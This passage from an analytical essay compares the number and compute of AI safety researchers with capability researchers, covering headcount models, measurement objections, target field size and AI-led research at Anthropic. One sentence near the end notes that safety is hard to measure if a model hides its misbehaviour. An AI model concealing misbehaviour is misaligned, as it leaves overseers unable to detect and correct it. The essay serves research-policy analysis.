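The ratio matters more if capability researchers shorten the time that safety researchers have to finish their work. Suppose dangerous AI arrives after a fixed number of person-years of capability work, W. C capability researchers take W/C years to do that work, and S safety researchers complete S × W/C person-years of research in that time. With 1,000 safety and 25,000 capability researchers, adding 100 people to each group increases the first by 10% and the second by 0.4%, so the amount of safety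 research finished before dangerous AI arrives rises by 9.6%. This is a simple version of Bostrom's 2015 claim that adding 100 talented people to both fields would reduce existential risk.

The model applies only if AI progress is limited by the number of people who work on it. If progress depends mostly on how many chips companies can buy, hiring another capability researcher barely brings the deadline closer, and the absolute number of safety researchers is again the relevant figure.

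### Objections to the argument

If researchers outside the listed organisations already do a lot of relevant work, as Leech argued, the field is larger and a newcomer adds less. A newcomer also adds less as the field grows. In the logarithmic model, someone who joined a field of 1,100 in 2025 added about a third as much as someone who joined a field of 400 in 2022. But the seventh member of a field may add less than the hundredth, because a field of six has hardly anyone to train newcomers or check their results. McAleese pointed out in 2022 that more researchers help most when a large problem divides into parts that separate teams can work on. Some problems in AI safety divide easily, such as testing many models for many kinds of dangerous behaviour, but a general theory of how AI systems acquire goals might come from a few people who understand the whole problem.

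People also don't divide neatly into those who work on safety and those who advance AI. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) tried to define capability work so that a law could limit how much computing power companies use for it. They noted that counting everything an AI company does as capability work would be simple and hard to evade. They proposed a narrower definition so that companies could still use computing power for safety, but counted doubtful cases as capability work. They judged the boundaries too unclear for any definition to predict exactly which activities will improve capabilities.

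Their caution makes sense for a limit that companies would have a reason to get around. In a headcount, it could reclassify many safety researchers as capability researchers. McAleese listed 90 technical safety researchers at four AI companies. Under the simplest rule, all 90 would count as capability researchers, and his total would fall from 604 to 514. Reclassifying only those whose methods also improve products would reduce the total by less, but someone would have to judge each project.

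Researchers also differ greatly in how much they produce. A reader of McAleese's 2022 count cited Price's law, a rule of thumb that half of a field's progress comes from a number of people equal to the square root of its size. Applied to McAleese's 604 technical researchers and the NeurIPS authors, the rule gives 25 and 160 leading contributors, a gap of about six to one instead of 43 to one. McAleese came to see Lotka's law as more accurate, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. But if output is anywhere near this uneven, persuading one exceptional researcher to move into safety could matter more than training 50 average ones, even though it would add only one person to the headcount.

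The two groups also have very different amounts of computing power. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports a company estimate for the week of 13 to 20 July 2026. By that estimate, other AI research and development at Anthropic used about 16 times as much computing power as safety did. The comparison understates the effort that went into safety, because safety research usually needs much less computing power than training a frontier model. For example, a researcher can usefully study a finished model's behaviour with a tiny fraction of the computing power used to train it.

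A major advantage of measuring computing power instead of staff is that outsiders could check the figures. Anthropic considers computing power one of the most verifiable inputs to AI research, according to *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026). *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how much computing power they use for AI development, safety research and serving customers, and that independent auditors verify the reports.

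Companies could also reallocate computing power much faster than they could retrain people. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a company that spends 64% of its computing power on capability research and 4% on other research, including safety. Under the paper's proposal, the shares would become 19% and 11%. The ratio would fall from 16:1 to less than 2:1 without anyone having to change jobs.

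Finally, a few people decide how companies use research. A manager who can delay the release of an unsafe model may do more to prevent harm than a large team whose findings the company ignores. Capability researchers have some influence too, and many are sympathetic to safety, so it would be a mistake to treat all 25,677 NeurIPS authors as opponents of the 604. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a 2019 survey of people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, in which 68% wanted AI safety, broadly defined, to receive higher priority. However, only 17% of those contacted replied, and respondents rated making AI systems safe and aligned with human values as less important than the American public did.

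### How many would be enough

The ratio of safety researchers to capability researchers does not show how many safety researchers are needed. Safety research might need only a tenth as many people as capability research, or it might be the harder problem and need more. One reader of Hilton's estimate suspected that the benefit of adding people falls gradually, with no clear point at which another person stops being useful.

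In 2025 a reader compared McAleese's figure of 1,100 people working on AI safety with the number working on climate change. The United Kingdom alone had about 690,900 full-time equivalents in green jobs in 2023, and renewable energy employed 16.2 million people worldwide. These totals cover far more than researchers, including people who install solar panels and maintain wind farms. A fair comparison would also count everyone whose job is to make AI products safe to use.

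McAleese replied that such comparisons can support almost any number. The Apollo programme took about 400,000 full-time equivalents, but Isaac Newton worked out the law of universal gravitation alone. McAleese looked instead at projects that were technical, fairly recent and aimed at a specific challenge, and concluded that "a few thousand talented and focused people" can make progress on a major technical problem. He estimated the size of these projects using ChatGPT with web search.

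At most, such examples show that a few thousand people can be enough. People remember such projects largely because they succeeded, and the same number might look inadequate in a list of similar-sized projects that failed. Many of the successful projects also had a single leadership and a clear test of success. AI safety's 1,100 people work across more than 100 organisations, and nearly half of these people do policy or advocacy. Researchers also disagree about what would count as solving the problem.

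Another reader accepted that a few thousand people might suffice but thought that having too few would be a much worse mistake than having too many. The reader also said that the field could, at least in principle, use its existing resources much faster. A standard result for stocking goods under uncertain demand can be applied to this asymmetry. If each missing researcher means a harm of u and each surplus one a harm of o, the best size for the field is the one that has a probability of u ÷ (u + o) of being enough. If being one researcher short is nine times as bad as having one too many, the field should be large enough to have a 90% chance of meeting the need. In that case, if the best guess is 3,000 people but there is a 10% chance that the problem needs more than 10,000, the target is 10,000.

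The reader's argument is convincing if the possible harm is as great as people in the field believe. But surplus researchers could have worked on other problems, and a field that hires faster than it can train people may do worse work. If the field grew 25% a year from 1,100 people in September 2025, it would reach 3,000 in early 2030 and 10,000 in 2035. By 80,000 Hours' broader definition, it already has a few thousand, so it may have reached McAleese's minimum or may be years away from it, depending on whom he would count.

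### Research that AI systems do

All these comparisons assume that people do the research. Anthropic's September 2026 post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies publish how much of their research and development is done by AI. Anthropic reported that its model Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

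IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Anthropic based the estimate on about 15,000 tasks sampled from its internal work records, chat messages and documents. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated the level of AI involvement, from none to full autonomy. More than 90% of the work was at least a collaboration between people and AI, but none was fully autonomous.

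If Claude did 26% of the work and people did the rest as before, total output would be 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35, times what the people produced alone, equivalent to hiring 35% more researchers in six months. The real effect could be much smaller or larger, because Claude was judging its own work and people still have to supervise the tasks it leads. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog raises a more basic objection, that the share of work done by AI doesn't account for how AI changes which work a company takes on. If Claude runs thousands of minor experiments that nobody would otherwise have run, its share of the work rises much more than the company's progress does.

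Researchers disagree about how much faster work speeds up progress. Anthropic estimated that staff productivity gains would have to be about ten times as large as those it had observed to double overall progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* rejects this estimate and guesses that overall progress would double if AI made employees work about five times as fast. The disagreement matters for headcounts because a researcher who works five times as fast would count as five researchers if measured by speed of work, but far fewer if measured by effect on progress.

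Outsiders can't easily check the company's evidence. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey about AI use provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. Much of this redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were uncertain what to conclude from it.

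AI assistance affects the balance between safety and capabilities only if it helps one more than the other. The ratio of effective labour is:

Effective ratio = (capability researchers ÷ safety researchers) × (capability speed-up ÷ safety speed-up)

Suppose there are 15 capability researchers for each safety researcher. If AI triples the speed of both groups, the effective ratio is still 15. If it triples the speed of capability research but makes safety research only 1.5 times as fast, the effective ratio becomes 30. Hiring alone would take about six years to double the ratio if the number of safety researchers grew by 21% a year and the number of capability researchers by 35%.

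*Measuring AI R&D Automation* gives a reason to expect safety research to gain less from AI than other AI research does. AI systems improve fastest at work whose results people can measure, and safety is hard to measure, especially if a model hides its misbehaviour. Safety could gain more in some areas, such as building tools to search long records of what AI agents have done. The paper found little data on whether productivity has risen more in safety teams or in other teams, and urges companies to track this. Anthropic's 26% covers all research and development, so it doesn't show how much of the work Claude led was safety research.

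The division of computing power allows a partial comparison. In the July week, about 12% of Anthropic's research computing power went to research and development driven by AI, and 6% went to safety. The two categories may overlap, because an AI agent can also do safety research. As AI takes over more of the work, these shares could become more informative than staff numbers, since a company can run as many copies of an AI researcher as its chips allow. The Decoder describes a scenario from Anthropic in which computing power is the only limit on progress. A safety team's size would then matter less than how many copies it could run and whether its members could check the results.

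AI could lower the ratio of capability researchers to safety researchers even as safety gets worse. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* warns that companies may respond to automation by employing fewer human researchers, which would leave fewer people to oversee the AI systems doing the work. If a company with 900 capability researchers and 60 safety researchers replaced half of the first group with AI, the ratio would fall from 15 to one to 7.5 to one. The company would still do at least as much capability research as before, and the same 60 people would have to check work that hundreds of colleagues used to understand.
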